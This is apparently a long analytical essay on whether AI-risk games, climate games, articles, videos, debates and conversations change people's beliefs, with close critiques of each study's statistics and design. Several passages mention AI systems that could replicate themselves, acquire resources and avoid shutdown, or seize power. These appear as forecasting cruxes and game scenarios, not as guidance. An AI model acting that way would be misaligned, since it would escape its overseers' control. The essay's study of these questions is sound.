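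The Secret Agent question has a more serious fault, because it doesn't distinguish the lesson the designers intended from a cruder one. They wanted players to learn that some bias is necessary and only some is harmful. For example, an image generator has to associate construction workers with helmets, or nobody would recognise the picture. But a girl who thinks all bias is harmful will disagree with "bias in AI is not harmful", as will one who understands the distinction. After the game, one of the older girls told her group that bias is "harmful in any way". The rise from 7 to 13 may therefore include some players who became more alarmed without learning to tell harmful bias from useful bias.

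The games were also part of a course. Before Secret Agent, the girls had a lesson on stereotypes and on how bias appears in AI images, and they had played Diversity Duel the day before. The lesson could account for some of the change, depending on when they filled in the first questionnaire. Secret agents are chosen at random and have to think about how to create bias while the other players try to prevent it, so comparing the two groups would be an easy way to study the effect of a role. With 16 players, however, the comparison would be between only four agents and twelve others.

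*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* used open questions with graded answers, which avoid some of these problems. The study also asked players whether image generators could draw readable text and realistic bodies, to see whether their ideas about AI were up to date. A few years ago the right answer was often no, but the best systems have since improved. Evaluators of AI-risk games will have the same difficulty with any question about what AI can do, and may have to revise the marking scheme for each year's players.

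### World Climate

Climate games have a longer record of evaluation than AI games. In World Climate, players act as delegates to the UN climate negotiations. Each delegation proposes how to handle its own greenhouse gas emissions, rich countries pledge money to help poorer ones, and poorer ones say how much they need. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the organisers then enter these decisions into C-ROADS, a computer model that has supported the real negotiations. Players immediately see their agreement's expected effect on the climate.

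Juliette Rooney-Varga of the University of Massachusetts Lowell led a study of the game with more than 2,000 participants in eight countries. *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports that 81% of them became more motivated to combat climate change. Motivation also rose among American supporters of free markets, a group in which denial of human-caused climate change is common.

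The sample is large enough that chance adds little uncertainty. If participants' answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 83%. People who negotiate in the same room influence one another, but even with 30 people per session and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the interval would extend only about three points either way.

We can't tell from the size of the sample how many people would have become more motivated after an afternoon doing something else. The 81% figure also doesn't measure how much more motivated they became, since a student who moves from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale counts the same as one who moves from 1 to 7. Players can also become more motivated to act without changing their minds about any fact.

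The World Climate result for free-market supporters is probably the most interesting one for designers of AI games, because it gives some reason to think that a role-play can engage people whose politics might incline them to reject its message. CSER most wanted its Civilization mod to reach people who find the danger from AI far-fetched, but the published evidence on Intelligence Rising comes mostly from people who were already interested in AI. A designer would still want to know whether the free-market supporters chose to play, and whether they also came to accept more of the science.

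Other climate games seem to have done well too. *ClimarisQ* (Faranda et al., 2026), a paper about a web and mobile game on extreme weather, cites a 2018 review of 46 studies of games about adapting to climate change. The review found overwhelmingly positive outcomes, including greater trust between players and more enthusiasm for learning. That many studies are hard to dismiss, and they should encourage organisers who mainly want people to enjoy a subject and talk to one another.

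The near-unanimous success may have other explanations, though. Researchers may be less likely to publish a disappointing evaluation, especially of a game they designed. Players who enjoyed the game may also give generous answers, and a bias shared by all 46 studies wouldn't cancel out. Early results for Bad News also looked good until other researchers reanalysed them.

### What carries over to AI

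Climate researchers have shown that studying thousands of players in several countries is practical. Role-plays about AI and climate treaties have much in common. In both, players may discover that an agreement everyone wants can still fail because each country gains by leaving the sacrifices to others. If players learn this from World Climate, they could probably learn it from an AI game too.

Learning about the danger itself is different because evaluators can check what players learned. Suppose a World Climate player is sure that modest emissions cuts by rich countries will be enough. C-ROADS, a model of the physical climate that scientists can check against measurements, then projects far more warming than she expected. A month later, an evaluator can ask her a similar question and mark her answer right or wrong.

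Nobody has a model of advanced AI comparable to existing climate models. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator has to decide the outcomes of many player actions on the spot, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. If a player learns from the game that rushed systems usually go wrong, that lesson reflects the facilitator's opinion and perhaps the dice rolls. The facilitator may be right, but an evaluator who marked the player's answer as correct would be measuring her agreement with the organisers.

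The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than in their own median forecasts. They did this partly so that players would conclude that progress might be quicker than they had thought, and partly to keep the politics familiar, since fewer years would pass before the end of the game. But a pace chosen for its effect on players was no evidence about the real one. Few scientists would recommend World Climate if its makers had exaggerated the warming in C-ROADS to impress people. The facilitators now say that real progress turned out surprisingly close to the sped-up version, which is a fair point in their defence, though a player in 2020 couldn't have known that.

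The contrast between the subjects is only partial. C-ROADS calculates how a set of pledges would affect the climate, but it can't predict whether governments will keep them. World Climate's players depend on one another's guesses about that, much as players of an AI exercise do. And some of what AI games teach doesn't depend on forecasts about AI. The Intelligence Rising facilitators say running the game has made them much more worried that a country losing the race might attack before its rival finishes. Historians could test that idea against earlier arms races, and a player could understand it without relying on anyone's forecast of how fast AI will improve.

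The climate studies therefore make it more likely that a well-run AI game could leave people more motivated or interested. They give much less reason to expect players' risk estimates to become more accurate, because players can discover their mistakes about the climate through World Climate, but an AI game has no agreed answer to check their estimates against. The studies also don't show how large any effect on AI beliefs would be. Most people have heard about climate change for years, while many have hardly thought about AI takeover. Their views might therefore change more easily, as they did among the less informed people at Harvard, and might also change back more easily when they hear the other side.

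### Length and setting

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising think people get more out of the game when they play in the same room. Players who met in person were often more engaged and less distracted by email, and tended to make more creative moves because teammates could argue face to face. The facilitators also found it easier to follow the game.

This advice is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that in-person play changes more minds. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in-person sessions resumed only in 2022. ChatGPT appeared late that year, and the facilitators noticed that players knew more about AI risk as time went on, so later players might have been more engaged on any platform. Engaged players may also leave with their views unchanged.

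There is even less evidence about how a game's length affects what players believe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on the literature on wargames. The simplest type, the decision game, gives players a situation and asks what they would do. It takes one or two hours and works online without much loss in data quality, while longer exercises produce more detailed information at greater cost. That advice is about what organisers learn from players, and an exercise long enough for that could still be too short to change what players think. RAND kept its exercises to two hours with no preparation so that it could repeat them with many different groups. The failed attempts at a much shorter Intelligence Rising do not show that players need a long game to learn, because a game whose rules take so long to explain can be hard to shorten even if players do most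 of their learning in the first hour.

Whether long games teach players more than short ones matters because long games take more of facilitators' time. The 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, enough for about 100 two-hour sessions. With ten players each, those shorter sessions would reach 1,000 players instead of 430. If the long game improved players' understanding by 0.4 SD on average, a short one would need to improve it by only about 0.17 SD to produce the same total gain, since 430 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.17. Someone training a dozen senior officials might still prefer the long game because they care most about the gain per person.

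An organisation that already gets regular bookings could compare the two-hour and four-hour versions by randomly assigning each group to one. It should test players on the day and again a few weeks later, because people who play for four hours may leave tired and do no better on a quiz that evening than those who play for two, but remember more a month later.

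## Games compared with reading and film

An organisation that can run a game could instead send people an article or show them a film, usually for much less money, so a funder needs to know what playing adds. Suppose players of a four-hour exercise finish with an average risk estimate of 18%, while readers of a ten-minute essay finish with 13%. The players made choices that changed the story, but they also spent 24 times as long on the subject, heard a dozen other people's opinions, had a facilitator to keep them off their phones and probably met arguments that the essay left out. Any of these differences could have produced the five-point gap.

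An active control with the same content and length as the game, plus a group discussion, would remove most of the other differences and show a designer whether players' choices matter. But that control would be a four-hour reading group, which is not a planned alternative to the game. A funder choosing between a game and an essay needs to compare them as they would actually be offered, without matching them for time or discussion, and to know the cost of each.

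### Clark's delivery truck

Education researchers have argued about such comparisons for decades. In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media*, Clark (1983) reviewed meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and concluded that no medium teaches better than any other. He compared media to a truck that delivers groceries but doesn't affect how nutritious they are.

Some of the studies did favour one medium over another, but Clark thought there were two other explanations. Students may respond to a medium because it is new, and the lessons often differed in teaching method as well as medium. For example, a game about an AI race might ask players to predict what a rival laboratory will do and then show them. If they learn more than people who read an essay, the reason could be the prediction and feedback, which a workbook could also provide by printing a question on one page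 and the answer on the next. According to the textbook chapter *The “Media Debate”*, Clark advised researchers to stop comparing media.

About ten years later, Robert Kozma returned to the question and argued that a medium's capabilities, combined with teaching methods that use them, can change how learners process information. Some people might therefore learn more about some subjects from one medium than from another. In the climate game World Climate, for example, software calculates the effects of whatever treaty the players agree on, whereas a book can only print results for a few treaties its author chose in advance.

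Someone who agrees with Clark could reply that a teacher with a calculator could do the same job more slowly. That is partly true, but players who had to wait a day for each result would try far fewer treaties. The disagreement is largely about whether a teaching method that depends on a medium counts as part of that medium. On either view, an evaluator would run the same experiment, removing one feature of the game, such as instant feedback, to see whether players learn less.

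Clark's argument is about learning, so it doesn't settle whether a game frightens or persuades people more than an essay does. A medium that reaches more people at a lower cost is also useful, even if each person learns no more from it.

### An interactive explainer against a PDF

Yiling Zhao and colleagues came close to a matched comparison in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They randomly assigned 605 people, about 200 per group, to an interactive explainer, a PDF with the same explanations, or no material. Google, where one of the researchers works, had made the four explainers, which covered language models, diversity, fairness and the assumptions built into datasets. In the one on datasets, users could change how a dataset categorized things and watch an AI system's classifications change.

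Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about scenarios based on real incidents. One scenario drew on an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women's applications lower. Participants had to identify the problem and choose ways to reduce it. The groups that received an explainer improved significantly on three of the four topics, while the untaught groups' gains were smaller or not significant. On two of the topics, the average overall scores were:

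| Topic | Group | Before | After | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Explainer | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 | below .001 |
| Datasets | No material | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 | .047 |
| Diversity | Explainer | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.12 | below .001 |
| Diversity | No material | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.08 | .06 |

On diversity, the results don't show that the explainer worked better than doing nothing. The gain was significant with the explainer and not significant without it, but the two gains differ by only 0.04. The p-values imply that the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so chance could easily explain it. To find out whether two groups differ, researchers have to test the difference itself.

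Zhao and colleagues did this with a regression, a method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a result. Leaving out the constant, their estimate was

score afterwards = 0.22 × score before − 0.01 × PDF − 0.04 × no material.

"PDF" is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "no material" is coded the same way. Among people with equal starting scores, the PDF group finished 0.01 below the explainer group (SE 0.03, p = .642), and the no-material group finished 0.04 below it (SE 0.03, p = .127). The researchers acknowledge that neither difference is significant, but still call the trial "compelling evidence" for interactive simulations.

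The trial gives useful evidence against a large advantage for interactivity. The 95% confidence interval for the PDF group's score runs from about 0.07 below the explainer group's to 0.05 above it. With groups of this size, a standard error of 0.03 implies an SD of roughly 0.3 in individual scores, so the explainers are unlikely to have beaten the PDFs by much more than 0.2 SD on this test. A longer test might have detected a difference in deeper understanding that a few multiple-choice questions missed.

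Neither format produced larger gains on every measure. PDF readers improved more at identifying problems with datasets, from 0.37 to 0.70, while explainer users went from 0.46 to 0.65. On solutions to fairness problems, explainer users improved more, from 0.61 to 0.78, while PDF readers went from 0.61 to 0.65. The researchers conclude that the best format depends on the topic. That may be true, but the study covered four topics and two kinds of question, and either format could have looked better by luck in any of the eight comparisons. The explainer's large gain on solutions to the diversity problem, which the previous section compared with Li's results, comes from one of those comparisons and is among the results most favourable to the explainer.

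The researchers also tested transfer by asking everyone about topics they hadn't been assigned. They compared each group's score on its own topic with its score on the others, and treated the lack of a significant difference as a sign that knowledge had transferred. The explainer groups met this standard on three of the four topics. But people who have learned nothing may also score similarly on every topic. Participants who were assigned the dataset questions but received no lesson had almost the same overall score on those questions as on the rest.

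Comparing the groups directly is more informative. Among people who did equally well on their own topic, the untaught group scored 0.14 lower than the explainer group on the other topics (p = .001), and the PDF group scored 0.06 lower (p = .19). The first result is the trial's best evidence that the explainers taught people something, but it needs repeating because the analysis adjusted for a score measured after the lesson, which the lesson may have changed. The comparison with the PDF group leaves it unclear whether interactivity helped.

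Software recorded how explainer users clicked and scrolled. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, most correlations between activity and improvement were weak. One exception was a correlation of 0.36 between one type of activity and improvement on fairness, but the researchers tested many such pairs, and keen people may both click more and learn more. If a designer reports that the average player made 40 choices, that shows that people used the game, but not that they learned from it.

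### Simulations that put the reader in the story

The explainers covered general lessons about AI rather than a future disaster. *The As-If Machine*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, is closer to an AI-risk game in that respect, because each participant is the main character in an imagined crisis. Participants answer questions about their lives, and the software turns the answers into a personal opening scene and a plot. They then write the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the software suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

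The first experiment had 1,007 participants, and those who used the simulation imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment because of cuts to training grants. The second had 894 participants, and simulation users imagined a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, another group read an expert's story, and a third used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The first two rows below show the published effects in standard deviations (SD). The third row is the second minus the first.

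| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: policy attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Simulation against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert's story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Reading alone made both risks feel about half an SD closer but had little effect on policy attitudes. The simulation added about the same amount of closeness in both experiments, but it substantially changed policy attitudes only in the satellite experiment. A designer therefore can't assume that players who feel closer to a risk will also support action on it.

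Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that attitudes change more when they aren't already settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years. In the first experiment, people who said they knew little about science funding became 0.32 SD more supportive compared with readers of the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly changed. The pattern was similar in the Harvard survey.

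However, the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments. They measured attitudes to science funding with two questions and attitudes to satellites with seven, partly because answers to the first two had changed so little. Asking the same kinds of questions about both subjects would have made the contrast easier to interpret.

The comparison with reading isn't fully matched either. The expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, whereas people using the simulation wrote about their own delayed care. The stories differed in mood and in whose life was at stake, as well as in whether people wrote or read them. The satellite story was a better match because it also described the everyday consequences of an attack. Even with that story, the researchers didn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of personal details.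 They could do so by having some people read a finished story about their own lives.

Participants' comments suggest two problems for designers of AI games. One person called the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility was the most common criticism in that experiment. Others became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy. A player who spends an evening imagining her family during an AI takeover might likewise remember the fear but give little thought to how companies test their systems. The researchers asked all their questions immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the changes in closeness or attitudes lasted.

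### What articles and videos changed in 2023

Nobody seems to have published a trial of an AI-risk game yet, but researchers have tested articles and videos about AI risk on thousands of people. Their results give designers a rough benchmark for games.

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. Each group read or watched one news article or video about AI and human extinction. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This 6.8-point rise is much larger than the 1.3-point rise in the main round of the AI Impacts poll, but that poll used short written arguments and asked a different question.

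The Observatory had no control group, so some of its 6.8-point rise could be a testing effect or a demand effect. The study is also more than three years old, and an article that surprised readers in 2023 may contain little that is new to readers now.

The surveys are more useful for comparing the items with one another. The share of people who added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction, or moved it up the list, ranged from 26% for the least effective item to 64% for the most effective. These shares count only upward moves, including random ones, but they can still help show whether some items worked better than others. With 50 people per survey, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest of ten equally effective items. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably worked better.

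Videos raised estimates more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points. The videos were not filmed versions of the articles, so this is the kind of result Clark distrusted. One was a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose reputation might have persuaded people in print as well. A fairer test would show the clip to half the participants and give its transcript to the rest. The Observatory's follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, examined how effectiveness varied with format and length, but articles and videos can also differ in their speakers, arguments and how much people trust the source.

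### Vivid stories

Film and games may have an advantage because they are vivid, but a short text can be vivid too. In an experiment with stories first drafted in mid-2023, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, matched for length and tone. One was about an individual victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

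Every story made readers more concerned, and the stories about individuals had a larger effect. Readers also rated those stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers didn't vary vividness separately from the presence of a victim. Readers who were already upset by a story might have rated it as more vivid.

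If a named victim makes a game moving, a campaigner could get some of the same effect by rewriting an article to include one, which costs almost nothing. This is harder for existential risk, because nobody has yet been a victim of it. But the most compelling story in the experiment was about an imaginary future victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and both games and short stories can include such characters.

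Vivid material may work less well on specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, more convincing than a dramatic near-future scenario. Neither clearly changed their beliefs. One expert dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

The action a game, text or film is meant to prompt also matters. In a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 Americans, fear and credibility were most closely linked to how risky people thought AI was, but support for regulation seemed to depend even more on the belief that regulation could work. A game in which every treaty fails might therefore make players more afraid and less interested in treaties. Designers could test this by randomly assigning some players to a version in which a well-designed treaty holds.

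### Experiments on headlines and campaign messages

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three better-controlled experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

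Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. A 0.25-point shift on the five-point scale, which has four steps, corresponds to about 0.56 points on the ten-point scale, which has nine. The effect therefore looks real but smaller on the ten-point scale, so an evaluator comparing a game with these headlines should copy the original questions.

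Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis", which holds that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI is already causing. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction (p = .051). In the larger third experiment, they raised it by an estimated 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The paper's title is a little firmer than this evidence, since a small distraction effect could still exist. But the headlines clearly didn't make people forget about bias and misinformation, which they still considered more likely than an existential disaster.

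An AI-risk game might distract people from AI's immediate harms more than reading five headlines does, because a game holds their attention for hours. An evaluator can check this by asking players and a comparison group about immediate harms as well as extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that existential risk is the wrong subject for reaching most people. They are campaigners who want the public to demand stricter AI policy. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which asked them to pick the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

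This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them compelling. It doesn't measure whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to act, and a message that comes last in every comparison can still persuade. People's ratings of persuasiveness also predict actual persuasion poorly, as O'Keefe found with pairs of campaign messages. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond their data when they suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with existential risk at all. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, people who read headlines about it did change some of their answers.

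Part of their explanation could support using games. They say that people struggle with AI takeover because it is abstract and unlike anything they have experienced. A simulation gives people a kind of experience, and *The As-If Machine* shows that this can make other unfamiliar risks feel closer. This effect has not been tested for AI takeover. Researchers could test it by giving some people a short simulation and others a message about the same events, then comparing the two groups on how close the risk feels, their risk estimates and their support for specific policies.

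### A longer read about catastrophe

The most recent results come from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and colleagues, who collected their data between January and May 2026. They mainly tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, and found little sign of this. They also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The analysis covers 97 people who had passed a reading test.

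Afterwards, these readers thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result for loss of human control, the subject closest to AI takeover, was inconclusive.

The packet may have changed people's views on control as well as making them gloomier. Participants answered one set of questions about control before reading and a different set afterwards, and everyone got the sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, it could have hidden a real increase. The questions about safety testing also changed, so some of the apparent loss of faith in testing might come from the new wording. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question was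 the same both times.

The experiment also included 718 people who read neutral texts about AI and answered the same questions. Comparing the Doomsday readers' changes with theirs would remove the effect of the different wording, which would be the same in both groups. Hou and colleagues instead tested whether the Doomsday readers' average change differed from zero. Someone evaluating a game could make the same mistake even after recruiting a suitable comparison group.

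### Getting people to start

Nearly all of these participants were paid to read or watch. Paying people is a sensible way to compare the effects of different materials, but it can't test whether a game will reach people who would never finish an essay, as Nick, the designer of The Choice Before Us, hopes his browser game will.

To test that, researchers could send half of a mailing list a link to a game and the other half a link to an essay with the same argument. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, 200 finish the game and 100 finish the essay, and either one raises finishers' risk estimates by 5 percentage points. The average estimate then rises by 1 point in the half sent the game and by 0.5 points in the half sent the essay. Sending the game has twice the effect because twice as many people finish it, even though the game is no more persuasive than the essay.

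With an SD of 20 points, researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that half-point gap directly. A cheaper approach is to count how many people finish each version without being paid, measure the effect per person in a separate paid trial, and multiply the two. This assumes that volunteers respond as paid participants do, which may be wrong. People who choose to finish a game about AI catastrophe could already be worried about it, and so may have less room to change their minds than people who play only because they are paid.

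## Games compared with debates and structured discussion

A public debate takes up an evening, as a tabletop exercise does, and some organisers measure persuasion as part of the event. The Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, poll the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins. These polls have no comparison group, and the organisers publish only the totals, which is a further weakness.

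Suppose 1,000 people vote on a motion before and after a debate. Support falls from 670 to 640, and opposition rises from 330 to 360. This could mean that 30 supporters changed sides and nobody else did, or that 180 supporters turned against the motion and 150 opponents began supporting it. From the totals alone, the number who switched could be anywhere from 30 to 690. Organisers can find the actual number by giving each voter a code and matching their two votes, as the Harvard survey did with its questionnaires.

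The net swing also favours whichever side starts behind. If 9% of each side changed their votes for reasons unrelated to the arguments, the motion would lose about 60 supporters and gain about 30, and its share of the vote would again fall by three points.

### The Munk Debate on AI

In June 2023 the series held a debate about whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and head of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds.

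According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), LeCun and Mitchell won, with support for the motion falling three points, although nearly two-thirds of voters still disagreed with them. Other reported figures differ. An early result put support at 61%, a drop of six points, and Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point gain for the winners.

There is a better reason for doubt than the conflicting numbers. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. In the online discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one commenter points out that many may not have bothered, and wonders whether the change is within the margin of error. A small difference in who replied could have produced the whole swing. If nobody changed their mind, but 40% of the motion's opponents answered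 the email and only 35% of its supporters did, the final vote would have been

(0.67 × 35%) ÷ (0.67 × 35% + 0.33 × 40%) ≈ 64%.

That is three points down from 67%.

A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience "changed their opinions", but 3% was the net swing, not the share of people who changed their minds. At least one commenter in the online discussion moved against the swing. This person agreed with LeCun and Mitchell on most points but ended up closer to Bengio's view, mainly because LeCun and Mitchell had offered nothing new.

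Even matched votes would be a poor measure of risk estimates, because people can disagree about how large a chance counts as a threat. Another commenter advised Bengio's side to explain at the start that they had to clear only a low bar. Dana, the hypothetical player who puts the risk at 5%, might vote against the motion at first and then for it after hearing that 5% is enough to count as a threat, without changing her estimate. Anyone comparing a debate with a game should therefore ask both audiences the same questions about probability instead of relying on the organisers' vote.

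### Eight weeks of argument

An hour or two on stage may be too little time for people who disagree deeply. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave a small group two months, April and May 2023, for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were worried about AI and included safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The sceptics began with readings on AI risk. Everyone then argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had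 to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged in their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'.

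Some of that movement had nothing to do with the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of those policy responses. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a non-catastrophic AI takeover, which the question didn't cover. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. A comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't take part would have helped Rosenberg and colleagues separate the effect of the news from that of the arguments.

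The project still gives reason to doubt that a single evening could settle disagreements about AI risk. Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. They had also thought about the subject before and held firm views, so we can't infer from their stubbornness how newcomers would respond to a game. But the project does show that people can come to understand a case for AI risk without accepting it.

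Counting who changed sides may also miss what people gain from such an exchange. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some updating, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory had evolved a little. Self-reports can be unreliable, but a yes-or-no question would miss what a scholar had learned about when her theory holds.

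### Questions that would change a person's mind

FRI's participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would be expected to change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for about an hour's work each.

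To see how a crux works, suppose Dana thinks there is a 20% chance that an independent testing group will report by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 13%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 3%. Her answers are consistent, because they average out to her present estimate:

0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

The average size of the change she expects is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. By this measure, an alarming event that she considers almost impossible is a poor crux. If an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance would raise her estimate to 90%, the average change is only about 0.2 points.

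One of the best cruxes in the project was close to Dana's. The question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things that nobody would observe by 2030.

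The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. A game in which an AI seizes power is not a real-world demonstration, so it would give sceptics like these little reason to change their estimates.

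Both groups also thought AI would very likely surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. A game that spends three hours showing AI becoming powerful might be illustrating what its sceptical players already believe. An evaluator could ask players a separate question about each of the four disputed points.

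Game evaluators could use a simple form of the crux method. Before and after play, they could ask players how likely an event like the one in Dana's example is, and what they would estimate the chance of catastrophe to be if it did or didn't happen. Suppose that after playing, Dana still thinks the event has a 20% chance, but would now put the risk of catastrophe at 17% if it happened and 2% if it didn't. Her overall estimate is still 5%, so a standard risk question would have shown no effect. But the average change she expects has grown from 3.2 to 4.8 points, because the game has persuaded her that such a test result would matter more.

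With this method, many players will give answers that don't average out to their overall estimate. Most won't spend an hour fixing them, so an evaluator might manage only one or two such questions and should report how many answers were inconsistent. A game could also teach players to attach great importance to an uninformative event. A panel of sceptical and worried researchers could guard against this by choosing the questions in advance. If the event happens, or the deadline passes, the researchers can check whether players changed their estimates as they had said they would.

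FRI also found that participants in both camps expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, a crux that matters for group games. The researchers think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it could also be a wish to fit in. Players who move towards one another's estimates could be doing so for either reason.

### Deliberation among ordinary people

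A deliberative poll is a more structured discussion, usually among people with no special interest in the subject. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite some of them to a meeting. Participants read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts from different sides and answer the survey again. Stronger versions add a control group that answers both surveys without attending. As in a trial of a game, the organisers should choose that group at random from people willing to attend.

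Makers of AI games could copy the recruitment as well as the control group. Results from a cross-section of the public would be much better evidence of a game's likely effect on voters than results from people who bought a ticket. The balanced briefing also matters because it can give participants good reasons to become less worried, whereas a one-sided game offers few.

### One-to-one conversation

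Conversations between two parties provide much more precise evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned people an AI or human persuader, and a control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

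The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a later experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

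| Persuader | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

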